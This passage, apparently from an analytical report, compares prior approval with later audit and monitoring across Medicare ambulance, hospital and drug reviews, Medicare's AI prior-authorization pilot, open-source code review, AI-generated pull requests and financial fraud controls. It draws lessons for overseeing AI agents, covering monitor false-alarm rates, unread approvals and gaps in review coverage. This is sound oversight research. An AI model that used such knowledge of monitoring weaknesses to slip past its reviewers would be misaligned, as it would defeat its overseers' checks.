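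Spending on the rides fell by 68% over the next two years (95% confidence interval about 36% to 84%). Eliason and colleagues also report a 68% fall in the number of rides, although their separate estimate for rides is about 60%. They calculate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion of the $7.7 billion it spent between 2003 and 2017 if it had required authorization from the start. This calculation extrapolates from the pilot areas, and Medicare had picked the first three states because they had so many rides.

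An ambulance company needed permission for each patient who rode repeatedly, rather than for each ride, and had to renew it periodically. Patients who use ambulances take about 20 rides a month, so one form covered many trips. This is closer to approving a standing rule than to reading every plan. Covering many trips with one form also made the check cheap. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running it nationwide would cost $28.6 million a year after the first year, while the pilot states alone saved more than $300 million in two years.

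In the first year, reviewers refused 65% of requests. The number of companies offering the rides fell by a quarter, and the patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders. Both changes suggest that the rule mostly stopped rides that Medicare should not have paid for.

Patients who lost their ambulance could have missed dialysis, but Eliason and colleagues found no sign of this, even among people who had taken at least 100 rides before the change. Their figures for this group make it unlikely that dialysis sessions fell by more than about 0.7% or that hospital stays rose by more than about 1%. The estimate for deaths is much less precise because few patients die in any one month. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter.

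### Why lawsuits did so little

The government had also been taking ambulance companies to court over dialysis rides. Eliason and colleagues found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases, and measured how spending in a court district changed after its first case.

| Measure | Change in Medicare spending on rides over two years |
|---|---|
| Prior authorization | −68% |
| First criminal case | −19% |
| First civil case | No detectable change |

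Most of the effect of criminal cases was deterrence. Only about 15% came from the indicted companies, and the rest from other companies in the district.

The effect was still small because, in Becker's terms, both the chance of being caught and the penalty were low. About 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 28 (2.4%) faced criminal cases and 44 (3.8%) faced civil cases. The law allows triple damages, but a company can't pay more than it has left. In the 27 cases with known recoveries, the government got back 51% of what it was owed, and in 11 of them it got back less than 20%. Eliason and colleagues put the expected financial cost of fraud at $72,000 for a company that received $5.4 million from Medicare.

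This is Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay, and it would remain even if detection were perfect. The researchers estimate that prior authorization would still have deterred a company more than the certainty of a civil suit. Criminal cases deterred more than civil ones, probably because an owner can go to prison even after the money is gone. But prosecutors had to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, sometimes with video of supposedly bedridden patients walking. Few specialised in health fraud, and the median federal lawyer who ever led a health-fraud case handled five criminal ones in a career.

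Lawsuits are a much weaker alternative to prior approval than a systematic sampled audit would be. At about $205 a ride, $5.4 million pays for about 26,000 rides, so a 5% audit would have examined about 1,300 rides at each such company. Each month, a patient with 20 rides would have had a 64% chance of appearing in the sample. Finding one unjustified ride would have exposed all of that patient's rides, since a patient who can walk to the car one day can usually do so a few days later. Medicare could also have deducted the overpayment from the company's next bill without having to convince a jury. Nobody tried such an audit, so the study can't show whether prior authorization would have worked better.

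### Auditing hospital stays

In 2011 Medicare began allowing four private firms, each covering its own region, to audit hospitals for unnecessary admissions. Software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder read the records. If the reviewer judged the stay unnecessary, the hospital had to return the payment, and the auditing firm kept 9% to 12.5% of it. At the programme's peak the firms audited 4% of all admissions.

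The firms chose the claims most likely to contain errors, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between two auditing regions. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.4% of its admissions audited, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.4%. She predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in its state, to exclude anything peculiar to a single hospital.

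Each extra percentage point of auditing in 2011 led to 1.9% fewer admissions the following year. Stays of up to two days, which Medicare considered the main source of waste, fell by 4.6%. The tax and road experiments did not settle how much a low audit rate deters people. These results show that a rate of a few per cent can have a measurable effect, at least when auditors choose their targets.

The size of the response is surprising because hospitals paid no fine beyond returning the money. In the earlier example, a shopkeeper had no reason to be honest if being caught only meant paying the tax she owed. A hospital has more to lose because it has already paid for the treatment. Suppose Medicare pays $6,000 for a stay that costs the hospital $5,400. The hospital makes $600 if it keeps the payment and loses $5,400 if an auditor takes it back. Admitting the patient therefore loses money on average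 if the chance of losing the payment is above 10%.

Short stays had wider margins than this, so there must be another reason as well. Shi thinks many unnecessary admissions were honest mistakes, which hospitals had little reason to prevent while Medicare kept paying for them. Audits gave hospitals a reason, and many bought software that checks whether a patient meets the rules for admission.

| Effect of one extra percentage point of auditing, per hospital, 2011–2015 | Amount |
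|---|---|
| Medicare's cost of auditing | $88,000 |
| Payments recovered | $232,000 to $721,000 |
| Total savings, including stays that hospitals no longer billed | $2.08 million to $2.57 million |
| Hospitals' compliance costs | $455,000 |

Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditing, and 72% to 89% of the savings came from deterrence. Counting only recovered payments would put the return at about $3 to $8. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. If their costs are included, each dollar spent by Medicare and hospitals combined saved about $4 to $5. These ranges depend on how much money Medicare handed back in a later settlement. Most of the hospitals' spending came in a single burst in 2011, which fits the purchase of software better than ongoing paperwork.

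Admissions did not recover when Medicare cut back the audits in 2014. The software was still in place, and hospitals may also have expected auditors to return, since they could look back three years.

Shi used a different comparison to look for harm to patients. From 2013, auditors could no longer challenge a stay that lasted past two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. A patient who reached the emergency department at 1 a.m. had to stay almost a day longer to pass that threshold than one who arrived at 11 p.m., so admitting the later patient carried a higher audit risk. In Florida, hospitals became slightly less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, and more likely to keep them under observation instead. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even among the moderately ill patients whose admissions fell by up to a quarter. The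 Florida data did not include deaths, and counting return visits would miss anyone who suffered at home.

The ambulance and hospital studies don't show which kind of check is better, because they concern different organisations. An ambulance company could spend the money and close before Medicare recovered it. A hospital has buildings, savings and another bill to send next week, so Medicare can get its money back, and the prospect of repayment influences the hospital's behaviour. A company that runs an AI agent can likewise ask whether the people its agent pays will still be there when an auditor finds a mistake.

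### Drugs, and the treatment that patients give up

Prior authorization looks less clearly beneficial for medicines. Brot and colleagues studied people on low incomes in Medicare's drug programme. Medicare randomly assigns a plan to those who don't choose one, and 91% of them stay in it. Plans differ in which drugs need authorization, so the researchers could compare similar people who did and did not face the restriction on the same drug.

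Prior authorization reduced use of a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. Across all drugs, the restrictions saved $96 per person a year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. The paperwork figure is an estimate based on earlier studies because the researchers could not observe those costs directly.

The remaining cost is the value of the drugs to the patients who did without them. Brot and colleagues inferred this value from how demand responds to price. If the restrictions had deterred only those who valued a drug least, the loss would be about $56 per person a year. If they had deterred people at random, it would be $207. Subtracting these amounts from the $86 left after paperwork gives a range from a gain of about $30 to a loss of about $121. The effects on health were too uncertain to narrow this range. People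 on low incomes may also value a drug highly without being able to pay much for it.

The value of the check therefore depends on whom it stops and which drugs insurers apply it to. In a simulation, extending authorization to every unrestricted drug cost more in paperwork than it saved. Insurers had already chosen expensive drugs with few users, where each form was most likely to prevent a large bill.

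The form may screen out some requests, because a doctor who doubts that a patient needs the drug may not bother to fill it in. This effect would disappear if software filled in the forms. An AI agent can likewise write any number of justifications for its plans with little effort, so its reviewer has to rely on their content alone.

### Wrongful refusals and delay

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the alternative to traditional Medicare, use prior authorization far more than traditional Medicare does. According to AcademyHealth (2026), they made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, almost two for every member. Traditional Medicare made about one for every 50 people it covered.

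The success rate of appeals doesn't show how often prior authorization wrongly refuses care, though critics often cite it. Naked Capitalism's *Feds Move to Rein In "Prior Authorization"* (2023) reports that 82% of Medicare Advantage appeals at least partly overturned the refusal. But patients and doctors choose which refusals to contest, and presumably choose the ones they expect to win. If they appeal ten of every 100 refusals and win eight, anywhere from none to all of the other 90 could be wrong.

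A sample of refusals that includes uncontested ones gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department reported on such a sample from large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, an insurer that refuses six requests in 100 wrongly refuses less than 1% of all requests. Across Medicare Advantage, that is still several hundred thousand requests a year.

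Surveys of doctors mainly document the burden of prior authorization. In a 2017 American Medical Association survey cited by Brot and colleagues, 34% of physicians had at least one employee who worked only on authorization requests. The association campaigns against prior authorization (Tradeoffs, 2023), and doctors who resent it may be more willing to respond. We also can't tell from staff numbers whether the patients needed the treatments.

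Insurers reply that the check is meant to reserve expensive treatments for the patients who benefit most. They can add that a successful appeal doesn't prove the first decision careless, because the doctor may have supplied missing records. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that some Medicare Advantage plans say AI tools help with clinical decisions and reduce paperwork. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) mentions a 2025 pledge by major insurers to require prior authorization less often, which may be a concession that they require it too often.

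An appeal can reverse a refusal but can't recover the time lost. Someone who contracts HIV while waiting for a preventive drug will have it for life, even if the insurer approves the drug a week later. A tumour can spread during a dispute about a scan. In these cases the patient's condition changes while the plan is awaiting approval, so doing nothing also has irreversible effects.

The earlier cost model assigned a fixed $10 to each false block and $2 to delay, which suits a late refund. In medicine, a false block or a delay can do as much harm as a bad treatment, and no later correction can undo it. A rule that requires a person to approve every irreversible action therefore also needs a deadline and a default if nobody answers in time.

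### Medicare's AI pilot

Since 1 January 2026, traditional Medicare has been testing prior authorization with AI in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs until the end of 2031. It covers services such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, but excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would put the patient at substantial risk. Six technology companies review the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

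According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, providers can either request authorization in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. The second route protects the patient from delay but puts the financial risk on the provider, which can be considerable: the average payment for a skin substitute was about $21,200 in 2024. Every claim for these services goes through one route or the other, so neither is a sampled audit.

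The first results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that needed no authorization, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely cause. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

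The companies started badly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sent in the first three months:

- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company was supposed to make an initial decision within three.
- In Arizona, the company had sent no authorization letters at all by late February.
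- In Ohio, the website for submitting requests was still not working a month after it should have opened.
- In Washington, CMS questioned the company's pattern of refusals.

The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records also contain reports of harm to patients. Cohen was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued for the records. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two. The hospitals have an interest in the outcome, and a senator who opposes the pilot published the survey, but the reported delays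 fit the backlogs in CMS's own letters.

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an advocacy source, reports that the share can reach 25% and that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS pays less to companies with poor quality scores. It also withholds the payment if the patient wins an appeal, but this safeguard works only when someone appeals. The hospital auditors also earned a commission on what they refused, but a refusal worth appealing cost the hospital money, whereas here it may leave a patient in pain.

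In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled, and the pilot was still running in November 2026.

WISeR could eventually test the effect of review timing directly, because the same companies apply the same coverage rules before and after treatment. For now, providers choose when they are reviewed, and those confident of being paid are probably more willing to treat first. CMS could remove this selection bias by randomly assigning providers to review before or after treatment, at least for services where a few weeks' delay does no lasting harm.

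## Observation of software projects: review before or after the commit

Many open-source software projects keep public archives of who changed the code, who objected and how soon. Some projects check every change before accepting it, while others let trusted programmers make changes first and expect colleagues to read them afterwards. Each project chose its own rule, so careful teams or risky code may explain part of any difference between the two groups.

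Programmers keep a project's code in a shared store that records every version. *Committing* a change adds it to the store. Users get the change only with the next *release*, which may come months later for a downloaded program or minutes later for a website. *Reverting* a change means making a new commit that restores the earlier code. Many projects now use *pull requests*, pages where colleagues can review a proposed change and see the results of automated tests before someone *merges* it into the shared code.

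A review after the commit can still come before any user runs the code, but on a website that updates within minutes of a commit, it would be an audit of code that has already run.

### Apache's two rules

The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* defines two policies for changing code in the foundation's projects. Under *review-then-commit*, a change needs at least three binding votes in favour and no veto before it enters the code. Some projects use the term more loosely and accept a review by one other person. Under *commit-then-review*, developers make changes at will, and others may veto them afterwards.

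Only *committers*, the people a project trusts to change its code directly, can cast a veto. They must give a technical reason, and in doubtful cases the project's management committee decides whether it is valid. A valid veto forces a revert. The other committers can't outvote it, and it stands until whoever cast it withdraws it. A single committer who notices a problem can therefore undo a change, but a change that nobody reads stays in the code. According to the glossary, commit-then-review may let more bugs through in daily practice.

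Roy Fielding, a co-founder of the web server project, listed the reasons for adopting commit-then-review on a slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998*. The main developers' time was fragmented, and reviews did not happen when people were working. In terms of the earlier cost model, the project was trying to reduce d, the cost of delay.

A project can also use both rules at different times. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Different Development Modes* describes a project that normally commits changes before review but requires approval for non-trivial ones as a release approaches. Mistakes are harder to undo once users have the program, so the project applies the stricter check just before release.

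### How quickly reviewers responded

*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared review before the commit with review after it on the Apache server, using the project's email archives and version history. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to six large projects, four of which also had data on review after the commit. The table gives the range of the projects' medians.

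| | Review before commit | Review after commit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Time to last reply | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Reviewers who replied | 2 in most projects | 1 |
| Issues discussed | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Only 2% to 3% of the issues found after a commit took more than a week to surface. The problems that someone noticed were therefore usually found within hours, compared with two days in the earlier deletion example.

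On the Apache server, reviews after the commit finished 37% sooner than reviews before it and raised 26% fewer issues. These figures are adjusted for the size of the change, the experience of the people involved and the number of reviewers. The committed changes may have been better in ways the statistical model didn't capture, or reviewers may have looked less carefully at code that was already committed.

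A more serious limitation is that only 8% of Apache's commits drew any reply, and Rigby and colleagues counted only those as reviewed. By custom, developers replied only when they had something to add, so a commit without a reply may have been read and accepted, or never read. The replies could have covered at most 80% of the faulty commits if one commit in ten had a fault, and at most 20% if four in ten did. The archive doesn't show which of these cases applies, so it provides good evidence about L and almost none about the detection rate.

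The number of reviews after the commit rose and fell with the number of commits. Rigby and colleagues infer that reviewers probably kept up, contrary to one developer's fear of "commit-then-whatever". But the same pattern would appear if reviewers always read a small, steady share of commits. Apache's reviews after the commit also depended on a few people, with the most active 5% of reviewers taking part in 72% of them.

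A proposed change that reviewers ignore usually stays out of the code, whereas an ignored commit stays in. About a quarter of the changes that people proposed to Apache by email got no reply, as did about two-thirds of those proposed to FreeBSD, an operating system. When reviewers run short of time, review before the commit loses useful contributions, while review afterwards lets unread code accumulate. Apache and another project, Subversion, also let core developers post a change and treat silence by a deadline as approval.

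### How LLVM and FreeBSD drew the line

The LLVM project develops a large collection of tools for turning source code into runnable programs. An older version of its policy required review of major changes before the commit, but allowed later review of small changes and of changes by a component's owner. If someone raises a serious concern after a commit, the project expects the author to revert it promptly, even if the author disagrees. It does not treat a revert as a criticism of the author. Reverting lets the discussion continue without holding up anyone else, and the same change may return almost unaltered.

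The two kinds of review also affect each other. Hähnle (2019), in *[RFC] High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*, suggested leaving non-trivial changes open for at least 24 hours, even after a quick approval, so that people in other time zones could look at them. Another developer, David Blaikie, disagreed. He took an approval to mean roughly that the reviewer would be comfortable committing the code and having others review it later. On his view, approval before the commit can be quick because others can still review the code afterwards.

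LLVM has since restricted how changes get in. A request for comments (*RFC*) on its forum proposed ending direct commits, on the grounds that "trust but verify" no longer suited the project's tools and scale. A follow-up *RFC* gave 31 March 2026 as the planned date for removing the last way around pull requests. The first proposal still let authors merge pull requests without a reviewer's approval, so review could still happen after the merge. It would mainly require every change to go through a pull request, where tests can run first.

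FreeBSD encourages review before the commit for non-trivial changes but does not require it, a policy that the developer brooks adapted from LLVM's in *Committers Guide*. In 2021, during quality checks for the forthcoming version 13.0, developers found problems in already committed code for WireGuard, a system for encrypted network connections, and the project removed the code from the release. *Statement on FreeBSD development processes* (Johnston, 2021) gives the core team's response, which promised a discussion of testing and review before commits. The checks kept the code out of version 13.0, but only after several developers had spent time trying to repair it.

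### Review coverage and change boards

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied whether components with less review had more defects after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that low coverage, meaning that people had reviewed few of the changes, was associated with up to two additional defects in a component. Low participation, such as approval without discussion, was associated with up to five.

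These correlations would overstate the benefit of review if teams that skip reviews also skimp on testing, and understate it if teams review their riskiest code most closely. The reviewer's knowledge seems to matter too. In Qt and another project, OpenStack, modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise.

Some companies require approval from a *change board*, a group outside the team that wrote the code. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports early findings from DORA, a research programme that surveys software organisations. It associates outside approval with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. The share of changes that failed was no lower. Board members who see only a summary may be unable to recognise a fault in the code, which would make s1 low and d high. But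 respondents described their own organisations, and companies that have suffered bad failures may be more likely to set up boards, which could hide a real benefit.

### What a revert can and cannot undo

Later review is practical in software partly because the version history keeps a full record of the earlier state, which is the first condition for exact reversal. Automated tests run on every change and catch many faults before a person reviews it. They miss faults that nobody thought to test for, so Apache Ambari's *How to Commit* tells committers that passing tests are no substitute for technical review.

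A company can also release a change gradually. Suppose the retailer gives new refund software to 1% of its customers. If every refund under the new software is wrong and staff take two days to notice, the fault could affect about 20 of the retailer's 2,000 account actions in that time. Rare faults take longer to appear with a gradual release, and at ten actions a day, one that affects a single action in 1,000 would take about 100 days to show up.

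The speed of a revert depends on who may order it. At Apache, a veto forces a revert. NetBSD, another operating system project, tells developers to ask a colleague to revert a commit rather than do it themselves, and to take unresolved disputes to the core team. This avoids fights over the code but can lengthen L.

Even an immediate revert restores only the code:

- If the project has published the faulty code as a package, other people may already have downloaded it and built it into their own programs.
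- If the code deleted a database, staff need a backup to bring back the records.
- If a programmer committed a secret key, the version history still contains it after the revert, so the owner has to cancel the key.

These cases need compensating actions, though there may be none that help. A project could review most changes after the commit and still require prior approval for those that publish packages, alter stored data or handle secrets.

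### When AI doubled the number of changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Output per active developer doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

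AI probably did not cause all of that. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is a 46% increase from using AI. Developers chose when and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

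| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the 11% applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and the tests of permission prompts showed that approval doesn't prove anyone looked carefully.

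Late in the period, the company responded to the backlog by starting to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The check still happened before the merge, so the study does not test a sampled audit.

Public projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group was therefore already getting less review than others before AI agents were in use.

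*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Apache's rule, by contrast, lets only people who have earned that freedom commit before review. A stricter proposal discussed by LLVM's developers, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, would let a maintainer decline to engage with a contribution that breaks the policy until its author explains why it is worth reviewing.

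### Why a flat revert rate does not prove equal quality

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that it can't rule out slower or hidden costs. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Neither figure measures quality directly. The revert rate is a product of three quantities:

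revert rate = share of changes that are bad × share of bad changes that someone notices × share of noticed ones that the team reverts

People may well notice fewer faults when they read less of the code, so the revert rate can stay the same while more bad changes go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of changes are bad, people notice 60% of those, and the team reverts half of what it notices and repairs the rest with new code. The revert rate is then 0.6%. If 4% of changes are bad and people notice only 30% of them, the revert rate is still 0.6%, but the share of all changes that are bad and unnoticed rises from 0.8% to 2.8%.

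Rapid growth also lowers the revert rate. If a team merges 1,000 changes in January, then merges 2,000 in July and reverts 20 of the January changes that month, reverts are 1% of July's total, although 2% of January's changes were bad. July's rate would reach 2% only if 4% of January's changes were bad. The distortion is smaller when teams revert bad changes within days.

Bug fixes give some reason for concern. He and colleagues estimate that fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data don't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This check would miss a fault that someone else fixed or that took a month to appear.

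The company could get a better answer by following each change for a fixed period, such as six months, and recording whether anyone reverted or repaired it. It could also have experienced engineers re-read a random sample of merged changes without knowing who or what had approved them. This sampled audit could find faults that nobody has yet reported.

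## Observation of financial controls: periodic audit, continuous audit and real-time monitoring

Company accounts can also contain errors and thefts that nobody has reported. Many companies hire an outside auditor to examine their accounts once a year, and some also check transactions every day. A daily check finds problems sooner, but still after the money has gone. A check that can stop a payment is a form of prior approval.

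### What an annual audit is for

The outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are free of *material* misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the statements. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance rather than certainty. If errors below $500,000 are immaterial at a company, a bookkeeper's theft of $40,000 does not make its statements materially wrong, and an auditor who misses it may still have done the job properly. Auditors also rely on samples and on documents, which thieves can forge.

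The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 completed investigations. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and concealed nothing in only 11%.

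Outside auditors were the first to detect about 2% of these frauds, although 83% of the organisations had their financial statements audited. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Fox (2020), in *Only 4% of fraud is caught by outside auditors*, put the auditors' share at 4% and complained that auditors aren't necessarily looking for fraud. The 2% and 4% figures don't measure how much fraud auditors would detect, because a colleague may have exposed a fraud before the auditors arrived. They also exclude frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred.

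### Preventive and detective controls

Accountants call a control *preventive* if it stops a bad transaction and *detective* if it finds one afterwards. Requiring a second signature before payment is a preventive control, while comparing the bank statement with the company's own records at the end of the month is a detective one.

A second signature adds little if both signers are committing the fraud together. Two or more people took part in 49% of ACFE's cases. The median loss in those cases was $224,000, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone. Someone with enough authority can also override a control, and investigators named such overrides as the main weakness in 19% of cases.

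Companies therefore use detective controls to check the preventive ones. AccountingTools' *Embedded audit module definition* describes software that looks for a missing approval code and alerts the internal audit manager. The software finds skipped approvals, but not approvals that someone gave without reading.

### The first continuous audits

*Continuous auditing* means running audit tests throughout the year, usually with software. One early method was the embedded audit module. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published in 1989) describes it as code inside a business program that records information an auditor may need. Groomer and Murthy built an example for a commercial database, with a screen where auditors could read the records. Such a module might log every sale discounted by more than 50%, or every order placed outside business hours.

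Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, took a less intrusive approach, which Vasarhelyi and Halper published in 1991. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explains how the system worked:

1. It sent copies of the company's regular management reports to a separate audit computer.
2. Software extracted figures from the reports, such as the number of bills due and the number held back because of errors.
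3. It compared each figure, and the relationships between figures, with a standard.
4. If a figure or relationship was too far from the standard, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen.

Suppose $1,000,000 of invoices arrive for billing. The company rejects $30,000 of them for errors and holds back $20,000 more than the day before, so it should bill $950,000. If it bills only $900,000, auditors know without reading any invoices that $50,000 is missing. The retailer could compare its agent's approved refunds with the money paid out in the same way. That would expose a refund paid twice on one approval, but not a refund that the agent should never have approved.

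Vasarhelyi recommends several levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern the audit software itself, while others go to operating managers, auditors, or both auditors and top management. He warns that most organisations probably lack the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds at first. The system also costs more to set up than a traditional audit because auditors have to describe the business process in detail, but it runs tests daily that auditors would normally run once a year.

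Managers also monitor transactions, but they do so to run the business, and they can stop or correct a transaction that looks wrong. Auditors examine whether the whole process works, including the managers' checks. An auditor who approved or blocked individual payments would later have to audit those decisions, which was the public auditors' objection to pre-audit. Vasarhelyi makes a related distinction between measurement, which uses copies of a system's reports, and real-time monitoring, which can interrupt a running process.

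### Ninety frauds among ten thousand alerts

Software can check every transaction, but when bad ones are rare, most of its alerts will be wrong. Suppose 100 of a million transactions are bad. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
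| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, or about one in 112. In the earlier symbols, with s for the monitor's detection rate and w for its false-alarm rate,

share of alerts that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × w]

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten correct alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, so almost half of all alerts would be correct. About half of the original monitor's alerts would also be correct if 1% of transactions were bad, as with the retailer's agent. So if an error-prone agent improves, a much larger share of the same monitor's alerts will be false.

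If the company blocks every flagged transaction automatically, it stops 111 harmless ones for each bad one. At $10 for each false block, as in the earlier cost example, this costs $1,111 per bad transaction stopped. If staff investigate the alerts after payment instead, at $5 each, the company spends about $560 per bad transaction found. No honest customer has to wait, but the company may not get the money back.

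Investigators may also get worse at the work, as the software testers seemed to. After dismissing a hundred false alerts in a row, they may dismiss a real one.

### Blocking, flagging and holding payments

Banks use different checks for different risks. In *sanctions screening*, software compares the names on a payment with official lists of people and organisations the bank is forbidden to deal with. A possible match stops the payment until staff clear it. A payment to a listed party would be illegal and hard to recover, so the bank accepts delaying some innocent people who share a listed name.

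*Money-laundering monitoring* mostly looks for patterns in payments that have already gone through. One cash deposit of $9,000 may be a shop's takings, but twenty such deposits at different branches in a week look like an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. For this kind of harm, s2 can be higher than s1 because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet when a reviewer sees the first deposit. Banks report their suspicions to the authorities, and American banks generally have 30 days to do this after detecting the relevant facts.

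A third possibility is to *hold* a suspicious payment. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. During the hold, the bank can call the customer or wait for the other bank to reply.

A hold delays a payment that the customer has ordered and the monitor has flagged, so that investigators can check it before the money leaves instead of afterwards. If they finish before the hold ends, they can stop the whole loss. With a detection lag of two days, a three-day hold is long enough but a one-day hold is not.

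The table shows the losses that each of the three approaches would prevent or recover across the 10,089 alerts, minus the cost of the check. It assumes that each bad transaction would lose $2,000, that a hold costs $2 in delay on top of the $5 review, and that investigators make no mistakes and finish in time.

| Share of a loss the bank can recover after payment | Block every alert | Pay, then investigate | Hold, then investigate |
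|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $80,000 | $120,600 | $109,400 |
| 30% | $80,000 | $3,600 | $109,400 |
| None | $80,000 | −$50,400 | $109,400 |

Investigating after payment is best only when the bank can recover almost all the money. Otherwise, holding payments for investigation is best, because investigators can release the harmless ones. But the benefit of the hold falls to about $19,000 if investigators finish only half the cases in time, the remaining payments go out automatically, and the bank can recover nothing afterwards.

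Under prior approval, a plan that nobody reads doesn't run, but a payment held with automatic release goes out when the hold ends, even if nobody has read it. An overloaded team can therefore let harmful payments through without anyone deciding to. The retailer could hold flagged refunds for three days and then release them automatically, but require an explicit decision before the agent erases an account.

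### How losses grow with detection lag

A hold of a few days helps only with problems that are discovered quickly. Most of the frauds in ACFE's survey lasted more than six months.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
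| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Part of this pattern arises because someone who steals every month takes more in two years than in one. ACFE puts the typical loss for each month a fraud goes undetected at $9,400. But its figures for particular types of fraud match the median loss divided by the median duration, so they are average rates over whole frauds and don't show how much a company would have saved by detecting a fraud a month earlier.

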